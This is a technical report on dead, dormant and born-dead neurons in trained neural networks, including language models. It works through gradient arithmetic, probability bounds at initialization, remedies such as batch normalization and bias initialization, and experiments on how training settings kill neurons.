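# Dead and never-activated neurons in trained neural networks

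## What it means for a neuron to be dead

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, many of which consist of neurons, small units that take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple function. Researchers call a neuron in a trained network dead if it outputs zero on every input that anyone has tried. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that in some layers of OPT-66B, a publicly available language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

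Studies use "dead" for several different conditions of a neuron, and a result about one condition may not hold for another.

### The neuron in an MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each block computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Attention blocks move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLP layers.

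Neuron i has input weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and output weights vᵢ. For an input vector x it first computes its pre-activation,

zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ,

then applies an activation function σ to get its activation, aᵢ = σ(zᵢ). The output of the layer is a sum over its n neurons, in most models with a constant vector on top:

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Li, You and colleagues (2023) write the layer in this form, without biases, in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. In T5-Base, one of the models they studied, x has 768 entries and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A neuron with aᵢ = 0 contributes nothing to the sum, so it adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever its output weights are.

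OPT's activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. The slope is undefined at z = 0, but *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) follows the convention of setting it to 0 there. Many newer models use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so any definition of a dead neuron in those models needs a threshold.

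### Why a dead neuron receives no gradient

Training measures the network's error with a single number, the loss L, and moves each parameter a small step against the derivative of L with respect to that parameter. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output y on one training input. The chain rule then gives, for neuron i:

- output weights: ∂L/∂vᵢ = aᵢ δ
- bias: ∂L/∂bᵢ = (vᵢ · δ) σ′(zᵢ)
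- input weights: ∂L/∂wᵢ = (vᵢ · δ) σ′(zᵢ) x

If zᵢ is negative, the first expression is zero because the activation is zero, and the other two are zero because the slope is zero. The gradient over a whole dataset is the sum of such terms, so a neuron that is off on every training input gets a gradient of exactly zero on all its parameters, however large the error. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, warned that a gradient-based algorithm will not adjust a unit that never activates. They also tested a "leaky" ReLU with a slope of 0.01 below zero, so that a negative zᵢ does not force the gradient to zero.

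A ReLU neuron is dead only if it is off on every input, since being off on one input is normal. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a toy network in which the ReLU gets no gradient from a negative data point, then gets one from a positive data point at the next step.

In this example, a neuron has input weights w = (1, 2) and output weight v = 3. It alone produces the network's output, 3a, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors over four data points. The table compares biases of −2 and −5.

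| Input x | Target | z at b = −2 | Output | Error | z at b = −5 | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

With b = −2, the neuron is on for the last two points and the loss is 3.5. The gradient on the output weight is the sum of each point's error times its activation, 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The gradient on the bias is 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, and the gradient on the input weights is 3 × (1, 1) + 6 × (2, 1) = (15, 9). The first two points contribute nothing to these gradients, although the network is wrong on both.

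With b = −5 the loss is 11, about three times as high, and all three gradients are zero. Raising b to −3.5 would lower the loss, because the neuron would then output 1.5 for (2, 1). But gradient descent uses only the effect of very small changes, and moving the bias from −5 to −4.9 leaves all four outputs at zero.

### Dead, dormant and sparse

Rister and Rubin call the set of inputs that a neuron maps to zero its dead set. For a ReLU neuron with non-zero input weights, this set is a half-space, consisting of everything on one side of the plane w · x + b = 0. They count a neuron as dead when its dead set contains the whole input domain. The meaning of "dead" therefore depends on the choice of domain, and several of the terms below differ mainly in which domain they use.

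| Term | Condition | What must be stated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Output is zero on every input of a dataset | The dataset |
| Completely dead | No possible input to the network activates the neuron | Nothing further |
| Born dead | Dead before the first training step | The dataset, and whether a neuron, layer or network is meant |
| Dormant | Average absolute activation is a small fraction of the layer's average | The dataset and the fraction |
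| Near-dead | Output of a smooth or gated neuron stays below a threshold | The dataset and the threshold |
| Activation sparsity | Share of a layer's neurons that are inactive on a given token | The tokens in the average |

The neuron in the example, with its bias at −5, is dead on the four data points. It is not completely dead if the input (4, 1) can occur, because there z = 4 + 2 − 5 = 1. If the earlier layers could never produce a first entry above 2 or a second entry above 1, the weighted sum could not exceed 4, and the neuron would be completely dead. Proving this requires knowing what the earlier layers can produce, which can't be determined by counting activations.

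Voita and colleagues note that the dead neurons they found in OPT, which were silent on more than 20 million tokens, may be impossible to activate or may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in that sample. These possibilities are harder to tell apart with smaller samples. The least active neuron that Li and colleagues found in the first layer of T5 was on for about 0.001% of tokens. If its activations fell at random, it would be silent through roughly nine in ten batches of 8,192 tokens, the batch size that Wild and Anderson (2024) used to count unused neurons in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*.

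Some definitions depend on how a neuron behaves over the course of training. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron inactive when it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead only if it then stays inactive for the rest of training. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients and updates instead of outputs, and calls a component dead when both stay small throughout training. Wild and Anderson object that the usual term conflates two properties, being zero everywhere in the sample and being unable to turn back on. In this report, "dead" means only that a neuron is zero everywhere in the sample, so whether it later becomes active again (called revival) is a question for experiments.

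"Born dead" is also used loosely. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) applies it to single neurons, while *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to a whole network. One born-dead neuron in a wide layer is a small loss, but gradient descent cannot train a born-dead network at all.

Dormancy comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron a score:

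sᵢ = (mean of |aᵢ| over the dataset) ÷ (the same mean, averaged over all neurons in the layer).

A neuron is τ-dormant if its score, which is its mean absolute activation divided by the layer's average, is at most τ. Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their formula the scores average 1. Suppose a layer has four neurons with mean absolute activations of 0, 0.02, 1 and 2.98. The layer average is 1, so the scores equal the activations. At τ = 0 only the first neuron is dormant, which in a ReLU layer means it is dead on the dataset. At τ = 0.025, one of the thresholds they used, the second neuron is also dormant, although it is not dead.

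The score also combines how often a neuron activates with how strongly. A neuron in the same layer that outputs 5 on one input in a thousand, and zero otherwise, has a mean activation of 0.005 and would count as dormant at τ = 0.025, even though it may matter a great deal for the inputs that activate it.

Sparsity describes a layer's activity on a single token, so a high sparsity figure does not show how many neurons are dead. Maas and colleagues illustrate this with two layers of four units. In the first, one unit is always on and the other three never are. In the second, every unit is on a quarter of the time. Average activity is 25% in both layers, but only the first has dead units. Trained networks can resemble the second. In T5-Base, about 3% of activations were non-zero for a given input, yet Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first encoder layer on 409,600 tokens. *Sharing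 Matters* (2024) reports that, in a fact-probing task, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example were inactive on all examples.

### How a neuron without a gradient can change state

A zero gradient does not guarantee that a dead ReLU will stay dead. While the neuron is off, the gradient of the loss with respect to its own parameters is zero, but its inputs can still change, and so can its weights. Dead ReLUs are nevertheless commonly described as permanently dead. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), for example, says that once a unit no longer activates on any training sample, its activation "will forever remain zero".

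A dead neuron's inputs can change because the other neurons keep learning. If training changes an earlier layer so that the data point (2, 1) in the example arrives as (3, 2), the pre-activation becomes 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The neuron is then active and has a gradient again, even though its own parameters haven't changed. In a transformer, even neurons in the first MLP layer can revive this way because, as Wild and Anderson point out, that layer comes after a trainable embedding and an attention block. In a simple network, the first hidden layer receives the raw data, so its neurons can't revive this way if the data are fixed.

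A dead neuron's weights can still change because the loss gradient is seldom the only term in the update. Most optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, so the weights may drift for some steps after the gradient vanishes. Weight decay lasts longer. It multiplies each weight at every step by 1 − ηλ, a factor slightly below one, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Dewulf and colleagues write it as a separate term in their update rule, alongside the gradient-based one. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone halves a weight in about 6,900 steps.

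Shrinking a dead neuron's weights is not always enough to revive it. If decay acts equally on the input weights and the bias, z shrinks but keeps its sign, so the neuron stays dead on unchanged inputs. If decay does not apply to the bias, z moves towards b, so the neuron eventually switches on if b is positive but stays dead if b is negative, as in the example. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) adds a different penalty, which pushes each layer towards preserving the lengths of the vectors it transforms, and describes a mechanism by which this penalty reactivates ReLU units.

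Dufort-Labbé and colleagues argue that neurons nonetheless die more easily than they revive, because each noisy update moves an active neuron and may push it into the inactive region, where the movement stops.

### Three readings of dead neurons

One hypothesis is that dead neurons' weights are left over from initialization and early training and serve no function. Deleting the neurons cannot test this on the dataset used to identify them as dead, because each contributed exactly zero there and the output would stay the same regardless. If the hypothesis is right, deleting them should also do no harm on data from other sources, and deleting them partway through training should leave final performance unchanged. When an unusual input does activate one of them, the resulting update to the residual stream should do nothing useful.

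Under the capacity interpretation, dead neurons are spare capacity that new inputs or further training could use. If so, text in another domain or language should activate some of them, and removing them should hurt performance on that text. Fine-tuning on a new task should also revive some, and a network that keeps its dead neurons should learn the task better than the same network without them. If resetting dead neurons to random weights improves a network, that supports the view that it had spare capacity, but it can't show that the old weights were useful, because the reset erased them.

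On the last reading, dead neurons can mislead analysts who infer what a neuron does from its weights alone. Voita and colleagues project a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. The same calculation returns a list of tokens for a dead neuron, even though the network never adds that neuron's output vector to anything. In the worked example, the live and dead neurons have identical input and output weights and differ only in their biases. If this reading is right, weight-based methods should give dead neurons functions or importance scores that overlap with those of live neurons, and the conclusions should change once analysts record activations and exclude the dead neurons. The reading is wrong if analysts can identify dead neurons from the weights, for example by unusually short input weights or strongly negative biases.

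The residue and capacity readings differ on what happens outside the probe dataset, the inputs on which activations were recorded to decide which neurons are dead. Each can be right about different neurons in the same layer. An analyst can go wrong under either reading, by including residue neurons and describing functions the network does not have, or by dropping every dead neuron and missing the functions of any that respond to rare inputs.

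## Theory of neurons that are dead before training starts

Most theoretical work on dead neurons concerns initialization, when a network's weights are still random draws and one can calculate the probability that a neuron, a layer or the whole network is dead. The oldest results are about whole networks. If every neuron in one layer is off on every input, that layer always outputs zero. In a plain network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, this destroys all information about the input.

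### How likely a whole network is to be born dead

Rister and Rubin bound the probability P(n, k) that a network of k ReLU layers, each with n neurons, is alive at initialization. They assume that the parameters are independent and that each is as likely to take a value v as −v, which holds for the usual random initializations. Their result is

(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P(n, k) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n² − n))^(k − 1).

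The lower bound comes from following one fixed input through the network. A neuron with input weights w and bias b was equally likely to have drawn (−w, −b), which would reverse the sign of its pre-activation, so it is on for this input with probability exactly 1/2. All n neurons in a layer are off with probability 2^(−n). The input gets through a layer if at least one neuron is on, so it gets through all k layers with probability (1 − 2^(−n))^k. A network is alive if even one input gets through, so its probability of being alive is at least this high.

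Rister and Rubin derive the upper bound from layers that are certain to output zero for every input. Layers after the first receive only inputs that are zero or positive, so a layer with no positive parameters can't produce a positive pre-activation. A layer has n² weights and n biases, each negative with probability 1/2, so all of them are negative with probability 2^(−n² − n). The network can stay alive only if this happens in none of the k − 1 layers after the first. If the biases start at zero, as is common, only the n² weights count and the bound is slightly tighter.

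| Width n | Alive at depth 10, at least | Alive at depth 10, at most | Alive at depth 100, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 87% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 26% | 99.8% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 73% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 8 | 96% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | over 99.9% | 91% |

For narrow networks the two bounds are far apart. In simulations with up to 256 layers and 1,024 random data points, Rister and Rubin found that the true probability always lay between them and moved towards the lower bound as depth increased. In deep layers the data points tend to survive or die together, so the whole dataset has about the same chance of surviving as a single point.

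At any fixed width, the upper bound falls to zero as depth grows, so a deep enough network is almost certain to be born dead. But a small increase in width compensates for a large increase in depth. Solving the lower bound for n gives the width n = −log₂(1 − p^(1/k)) needed for a probability p of being alive. For p = 99%, ten layers need a width of 10, a hundred layers need 14 and a thousand layers need 17.

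### Why a dead layer leaves only a constant to learn

Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, trained ten-layer networks of width 2 to reproduce |x| for x between −√3 and √3. A single hidden layer of two neurons can compute this function exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but about 90% of the trained networks output a constant. The result was the same for three standard initializations and eight optimizers, including plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, which also uses estimates of the loss's curvature.

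Lu and colleagues prove that training can't repair such a network. If one layer outputs zero on every input, the layers after it always receive the same vector, so the network's output is a constant set by those later layers' parameters. The dead layer and the layers before it get no gradient, because every path from their parameters to the loss runs through neurons whose slope is zero. The earlier layers therefore can't revive the dead one by changing its inputs, and gradient descent can only adjust the constant. With squared error, the best constant is the mean of the target function, which is √3/2, or about 0.87, for |x|. With absolute error, it is the median. Lu and colleagues saw networks converge to the mean or the median according to the loss they used.

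The theory can also be used to estimate how many of these networks were dead from the start. Lu and colleagues derive the exact probability for networks of width 2 with a single input and no biases by tracking, layer by layer, which neurons are on for positive x and which for negative x. Applying their calculation to nine ReLU layers and a linear output layer gives about an 87% chance that the network is born dead, close to the observed 90%. Roughly another 10% of networks are dead for all positive x or for all negative x, which fits the rarer runs in which their networks learned part of the function and output a constant on the rest.

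*A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* repeats the test with ten hidden layers. With He initialization, a standard method that sets the variance of the weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs, only 4.5% of 1,000 networks avoided collapse. Lu and colleagues calculated that about 10% of networks this deep start out alive, so some of the collapsed networks may have died during training.

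### Single neurons in wide layers

Language models are wide enough that a whole network being dead at initialization is not a practical concern. In one of T5-Base's 3,072-neuron layers, the chance that every neuron is off for a given input at initialization is 2^(−3072), which is below 10^(−900). Individual neurons in such a layer can still be dead at initialization, and their number depends on where the layer's inputs lie.

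Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, works out when a neuron with a single input x is dead before training. Its pre-activation wx + b changes sign at x = −b/w, and the neuron is dead if all the data lie on the side where the pre-activation is negative. When b = 0, the sign changes at x = 0. In that case, no neuron is dead if the data include both positive and negative values, but if all the values are positive, every neuron with a negative weight is dead, which is half of the neurons.

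Steinwart also shows why a small positive bias is better than a small negative one. If the data is spread from −1 to 1 and the weights come from a standard normal distribution, the roughly 8% of neurons whose weight is smaller than 0.1 in size never switch on when b = −0.1. When b = 0.1, these neurons are always on and act as linear functions of x, which limits what they add to the network, but they still receive a gradient.

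For neurons with many inputs, the equivalent of all-positive data is data whose mean is far from zero. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) derive the share of units that are dead in this case. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to re-express another model's activations as combinations of a few features. Each hidden unit is one feature. At initialization its pre-activation is w · x, where w is a random vector of length 1, so the unit behaves like a ReLU neuron with no bias.

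Let μ be the mean of the inputs, σ the vector of standard deviations of their d entries, and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. The offset, which Simon and colleagues write as γ, is ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, the distance of the mean input from zero divided by the spread of the inputs. The derivation splits the pre-activation into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ).

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. Because w points in a random direction, the shift is approximately normally distributed across features, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The second part, the signal, changes with the input and has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

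A feature with a negative shift is alive only if the signal exceeds the size of that shift on at least one of the N inputs tested. If the signal is also normally distributed, then about one input in N exceeds C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. Simon and colleagues therefore count a feature as dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift removes d, and the share of dead features is

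P(dead) = Φ(−C / offset).

| Offset | Dead on 10,000 inputs | Dead on 100,000 inputs | Dead on 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 43% | 42% | 41% |

The share of dead features rises steeply with the offset and levels off at 50%, where the sign of w · μ alone determines whether a feature is always on or always off. A larger sample lowers the number of dead features because each feature has more chances to activate, but at high offsets even a hundred times more data makes little difference.

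ReLU layers produce some offset by themselves because their outputs are never negative, but it is small in a wide network. If pre-activations are normally distributed around zero, the outputs have a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58, which gives an offset of 0.68. At that offset, the formula predicts that practically no neurons in the next layer are born dead.

The formula also helps explain why deep, narrow networks approach Rister and Rubin's lower bound. When the offset is very large, each neuron is on for all the data or for none of it, with equal probability, so all n neurons are dead with probability 2^(−n), the same as for a single input. Rister and Rubin's proof of this convergence assumes that the ratio of the spread of a layer's outputs to their mean shrinks quickly with depth. In their simulations, the spread shrank exponentially but this ratio did not,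 and the networks still approached the lower bound.

A neuron born dead in this way has a weight vector of the same length as those of its live neighbors, and the same zero bias. It differs only in that its weight vector points away from the mean input, μ. An analyst who has the weights but doesn't know μ can't identify it, which supports the view that weights alone can mislead. Its weights also keep their random initial values until something other than the gradient changes them, as the residue reading supposes. The capacity reading is still possible, because data with a different mean could activate the neuron.

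### How well the offset formula predicts real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data in which they set the offset themselves. The share of features that never had a positive pre-activation closely followed the predicted curve whether they changed the mean or the spread, which is evidence that the ratio is what matters. They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between the offset and the share of features dead in this way was 0.82, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order.

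In several layers of two protein models, ESM3 and ESM2-650M, the share of dead features was 5–15% lower than the formula predicted, a kind of error that a rank correlation doesn't measure. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but the signal in these layers has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, so it activated features that the formula counts as dead. Simon and colleagues conclude that the formula is best used as an upper bound, and is accurate when tails are close to normal, as they are in most of the layers they measured.

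The result also depends on rescaling each token's activations to a common size before measuring the offset, because a few tokens with very large activations can inflate the spread and hide a large mean. Without this step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

Some of the death rates in the paper are far above 50%, including 98% at initialization for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. These rates have a second cause. The autoencoders keep only the k largest pre-activations for each input and set the rest to zero, so a feature with a positive pre-activation can still be dead if it never ranks among the top k. Simon and colleagues derive a death rate of Φ(t − C/offset) for these autoencoders, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of features. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, the limit at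 high offsets is 99.2%. The rank correlation for this version was 0.89, but a ReLU MLP doesn't rank its pre-activations against each other, so only the version with the 50% limit applies to it.

### Initializations and architectures that prevent death

The calculations above assume random signs, parameters chosen without using the data, and layers that pass information only through their neurons. Each remedy drops at least one of these assumptions.

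Rister and Rubin's own proposal, sign flipping, uses the training data. They pass the data through the random network one layer at a time and count how many of the surviving points each layer kills. If a layer kills more than half, they negate all its parameters, which makes the negative pre-activations positive. At least half the points that reach each layer then survive it, so at least 1 in 2^k survive all k layers. For ten layers that guarantees only about one point in a thousand, but far more survived in their simulations. The method protects the network as a whole rather than individual neurons, because negating a layer revives its dead neurons but kills every neuron that was on for all the data.

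Other methods use the data to remove the shift. Simon and colleagues initialize the autoencoder's bias to the mean of the activations, so the encoder receives x − μ and the shift is zero for every feature. This reduced the share of features dead at initialization from 83% to almost none for ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. Steinwart proposes an initialization that uses each layer's inputs to spread the neurons' active and inactive regions across the data.

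Batch normalization has a similar effect inside the network. It subtracts the batch average from each neuron's pre-activation. A pre-activation that varies across the batch is then positive on at least one input, so the neuron does not start out dead on that batch, provided the bias added afterwards starts at zero. Lu and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization avoided collapse and learned their target functions. Rister and Rubin found that it kept networks alive but left the share of surviving data points unchanged at (1 − 2^(−n))^k.

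Lu and colleagues also tried weight normalization, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, and dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training. Neither prevented collapse. Rescaling the weights can't change a pre-activation's sign, and dropout only adds more zeros. Layer normalization in transformers doesn't remove the shift either, because it normalizes each token's vector separately, so anything all tokens share remains.

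Rister and Rubin's lower bound starts from a probability of 1/2, which asymmetric initialization changes. *Farkas layers* (2019) summarizes later work by Lu and coauthors, who proposed drawing weights from an asymmetric distribution so that fewer networks are born dead. Asymmetry helps only if it favors positive pre-activations. In their 2018 experiments, Lu and colleagues counted orthogonal initialization as asymmetric. This method makes the weight vectors perpendicular to each other, and it lowered the probability of collapse only slightly. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) reports that another distribution, RAAI, made born-dead networks much rarer but did not eliminate them.

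*Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaces random initial weights with a fixed matrix in which the weights leaving each input add up to nearly the same number. In the paper's example with two inputs and three neurons, the sums are about 1.24 and 1.21. If all these sums are positive and no input is negative, the layer's pre-activations add up to a positive number unless every input is zero, so at least one neuron is on. The layer as a whole therefore can't be born dead, though individual neurons in it can be.

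The method in *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* repeatedly redraws the weights of randomly chosen layers. In its theory, the probability of a born-dead network falls to zero as the number of redraws grows. But the redraws also make almost all the weights positive, so most neurons never switch off and the network becomes close to linear. In the |x| test, the share of networks that avoided collapse rose from 4.5% to about 40% after five redraws and then stopped improving.

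Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input as in a transformer, let information and gradients bypass a dead layer, though they don't stop individual neurons from dying. The network's probability of survival is therefore no longer the product of its layers' survival probabilities. Rister and Rubin note that in networks with connections that skip layers, the probability of death depends on the shortest path from input to output.

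### What initialization can explain in large transformers

Transformers combine wide layers with residual connections, so the theory implies that a large language model is very unlikely to be born dead as a whole. For single neurons, the main risk in the theory is the offset of each MLP layer's inputs. The algebra is the same for an autoencoder feature and an MLP neuron with random weights and zero bias, but Simon and colleagues tested the formula on autoencoders, mostly with activations from already trained models. A transformer's MLP neurons receive their first inputs from a network that is still random, and the offset of those inputs may be quite different.

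None of these calculations extends past the first training steps, because gradient descent makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, and their signs are no longer random. Rister and Rubin restrict their conclusions to random initialization for this reason. Researchers need experiments to find out what happens when they set the offset and then train the network.

The theory limits how many dead neurons initialization can explain. To be dead on a dataset, a neuron must be off on the first input in it, and with symmetric random weights the probability of that is 1/2. The expected share of born-dead neurons in a layer is therefore at most 50%, whatever the offset and whether or not the signal is normally distributed. In a layer with thousands of neurons, chance could push the share only slightly above that. Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers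 of OPT-66B were dead. If OPT's weights started out symmetric, as is usual, at least a fifth of the neurons in those layers must have been able to activate on the same text at initialization and lost the ability during training.

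## Experiments on how neurons die during training

A ReLU neuron dies when a training step pushes its pre-activation below zero on every input in the dataset. It then gets no gradient that could revive it. Researchers have changed how often this happens by varying the learning rate, gradient noise, regularization and inputs. There is less evidence on how often dead neurons revive.

### How a single step can switch a neuron off

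The example neuron has input weights (1, 2), bias −2 and output weight 3, and is active on two data points, (1, 1) and (2, 1). The network's output is too high on both, so gradient descent lowers the neuron's pre-activation. The gradients are (15, 9) for the input weights, 9 for the bias and 5 for the output weight. After one step with learning rate η, the pre-activation is 1 − 33η on (1, 1) and 2 − 48η on (2, 1).

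| Learning rate | z on (1, 1) | z on (2, 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.52 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.40 | 11 |

The short step cuts the loss by two thirds. The long step goes in the same direction but too far, leaving the neuron dead on all four data points and tripling the loss. Any learning rate above 1/24, or about 0.042, kills this neuron in one step.

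A step computed on one input also changes the pre-activation on all the others. If the neuron is on for input x, a plain gradient step on x changes the pre-activation on another input x′ by

Δz(x′) = −η (v · δ)(x · x′ + 1).

Only the last factor depends on x′. If it is positive for every pair of inputs, a step that lowers the pre-activation on one input lowers it on all of them. The factor is always positive in a layer that receives ReLU outputs, because the layer's inputs are never negative.

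In other layers, how much a step changes the pre-activation on other inputs depends on the offset. Averaged over pairs of different inputs, x · x′ is ‖μ‖², while the product of an input with itself averages ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Ignoring the bias, a step therefore moves the pre-activation on other inputs, on average, by offset² / (1 + offset²) times as much as on the input that caused it. This ratio is 4% at an offset of 0.2, 50% at 1 and 96% at 5, so at a high offset the neuron's pre-activations on different inputs rise and fall almost together.

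### How far one Adam step can move a neuron

Many networks train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average r of the squared gradient. It then changes the parameter by

−η m / (√r + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. While the gradient is steady, m and √r are about the same size, so each parameter moves by about η per step, however small its gradient is.

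Norton (2026) points out in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that the pre-activation can move much further than any single weight, because the weight changes add up. Take a neuron with 3,136 inputs, all of size 1, and a learning rate of 0.001. If every weight changes by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the pre-activation, one step lowers it by 3,136 × 0.001, or about 3.1. With He initialization, its typical starting size is only about 1.4. If the weight changes had random signs, the pre-activation would typically move by 0.056. Norton cites measurements by Kosson and coauthors showing that weight changes do line up with the inputs early in language model training.

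Steps can be longer still when the gradient suddenly grows, because r adapts more slowly than m. By default, m keeps 0.9 of its old value at each step and r keeps 0.999. Suppose that, well into training, a parameter's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a constant value g. After k steps, m is (1 − 0.9^k) g and r is (1 − 0.999^k) g². The step, measured in learning rates, is therefore

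(1 − 0.9^k) / √(1 − 0.999^k).

| Steps since the jump | 1 | 5 | 12 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size in learning rates | 3.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

At the peak, aligned weight changes would move the pre-activation of the 3,136-input neuron by about 21 in one step.

With Adam, a single gradient spike can also carry a neuron far past zero. If the gradient is large once and then returns to zero, the parameter moves by about 32 times the learning rate in total, but by only 3.2 times the learning rate in the first step. A neuron that dies in that first step gets no further gradient, but Adam still moves its weights in the same direction by nearly 29 times the learning rate.

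### Killing single neurons on purpose

The most direct test of whether large steps kill neurons is to give one neuron a much higher learning rate than the rest. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) did this in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a typical "attack", Evci multiplied the learning rate of one neuron's weights by 100 for one step in every ten, ten times in total. The neuron's bias and the rest of the network trained normally.

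Evci measures how dead a neuron is by replacing its pre-activation with its average and recording how much the loss changes. By this measure, a neuron that is always on at the same level counts as dead, although it is not dead in the sense used here. In a network with batch normalization, the same attack made one first-layer neuron almost replaceable by its average and left another nearly unchanged. Stronger attacks made the neurons easier to replace, but the timing of the attack had no clear effect. None of these attacks visibly changed the training loss, so similar deaths in ordinary training could go unnoticed.

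Plain ReLU neurons, without batch normalization, were harder to kill. Most of the ones Evci targeted became more important to the network, because the large steps stretched their pre-activations without changing which inputs turned them on. Two of the four neurons in the second layer reacted differently. The pre-activations of one moved below zero across the validation set, and replacing it with a constant no longer affected the loss. Large steps can therefore kill a ReLU neuron, but only if they shift its pre-activations down together. Evci tried this on only a handful of neurons.

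### Which training settings kill more neurons

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted neuron deaths throughout ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They treated each of its 3,904 filters as one neuron and called a neuron inactive if its output stayed below 0.01 on the training data. The number of inactive neurons jumped early in training, fluctuated slightly and then leveled off. It also rose when they replaced ReLU with smooth or leaky activation functions, though not always as sharply.

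Batch normalization keeps neurons from being dead at initialization, but it doesn't prevent these deaths. It standardizes each pre-activation, multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. If training lowers the scale to 0.1 and the bias to −0.5, the neuron activates only when its original pre-activation is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

This is one reason why regularization, a penalty on large parameters, killed more neurons in their experiments. The penalty brings pre-activations close to zero, where a small step can turn the neuron off. A stronger penalty produced more dead neurons with either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Penalizing only the scales in the batch normalization layers was enough to produce this effect.

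A higher learning rate or a smaller batch also killed more neurons, even when the number of training steps stayed the same. Both make each update noisier. To find out whether noise alone can kill neurons, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained a small MLP on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and changed the update in several ways:

- In one version they computed the gradient on a single image and subtracted the gradient over the whole dataset. What remained was pure sampling noise, with no overall direction that would reduce the loss. It killed about as many neurons as ordinary SGD.
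- In another version they added random Gaussian noise to the weights of all neurons, dead or alive. Far fewer dead neurons accumulated.
- When they added the same Gaussian noise only to live neurons, dead neurons accumulated much faster.

The two Gaussian versions added the same amount of noise to live neurons. Noise can move dead neurons back across zero only if it reaches them, and SGD noise doesn't. This is good evidence for the one-way trap that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues propose, although the results are averaged over three runs of a small network.

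They also model the trap as a simple random walk that stops for good when it reaches zero. If a neuron starts at distance w₀ from zero, the probability that it is still alive after t steps is erf(w₀ / √(2ηt)), where erf is the error function and η is the learning rate. If 68% of neurons are alive after some number of steps, the model predicts 38% after four times as many steps, or with four times the learning rate, and 20% after sixteen times as many steps.

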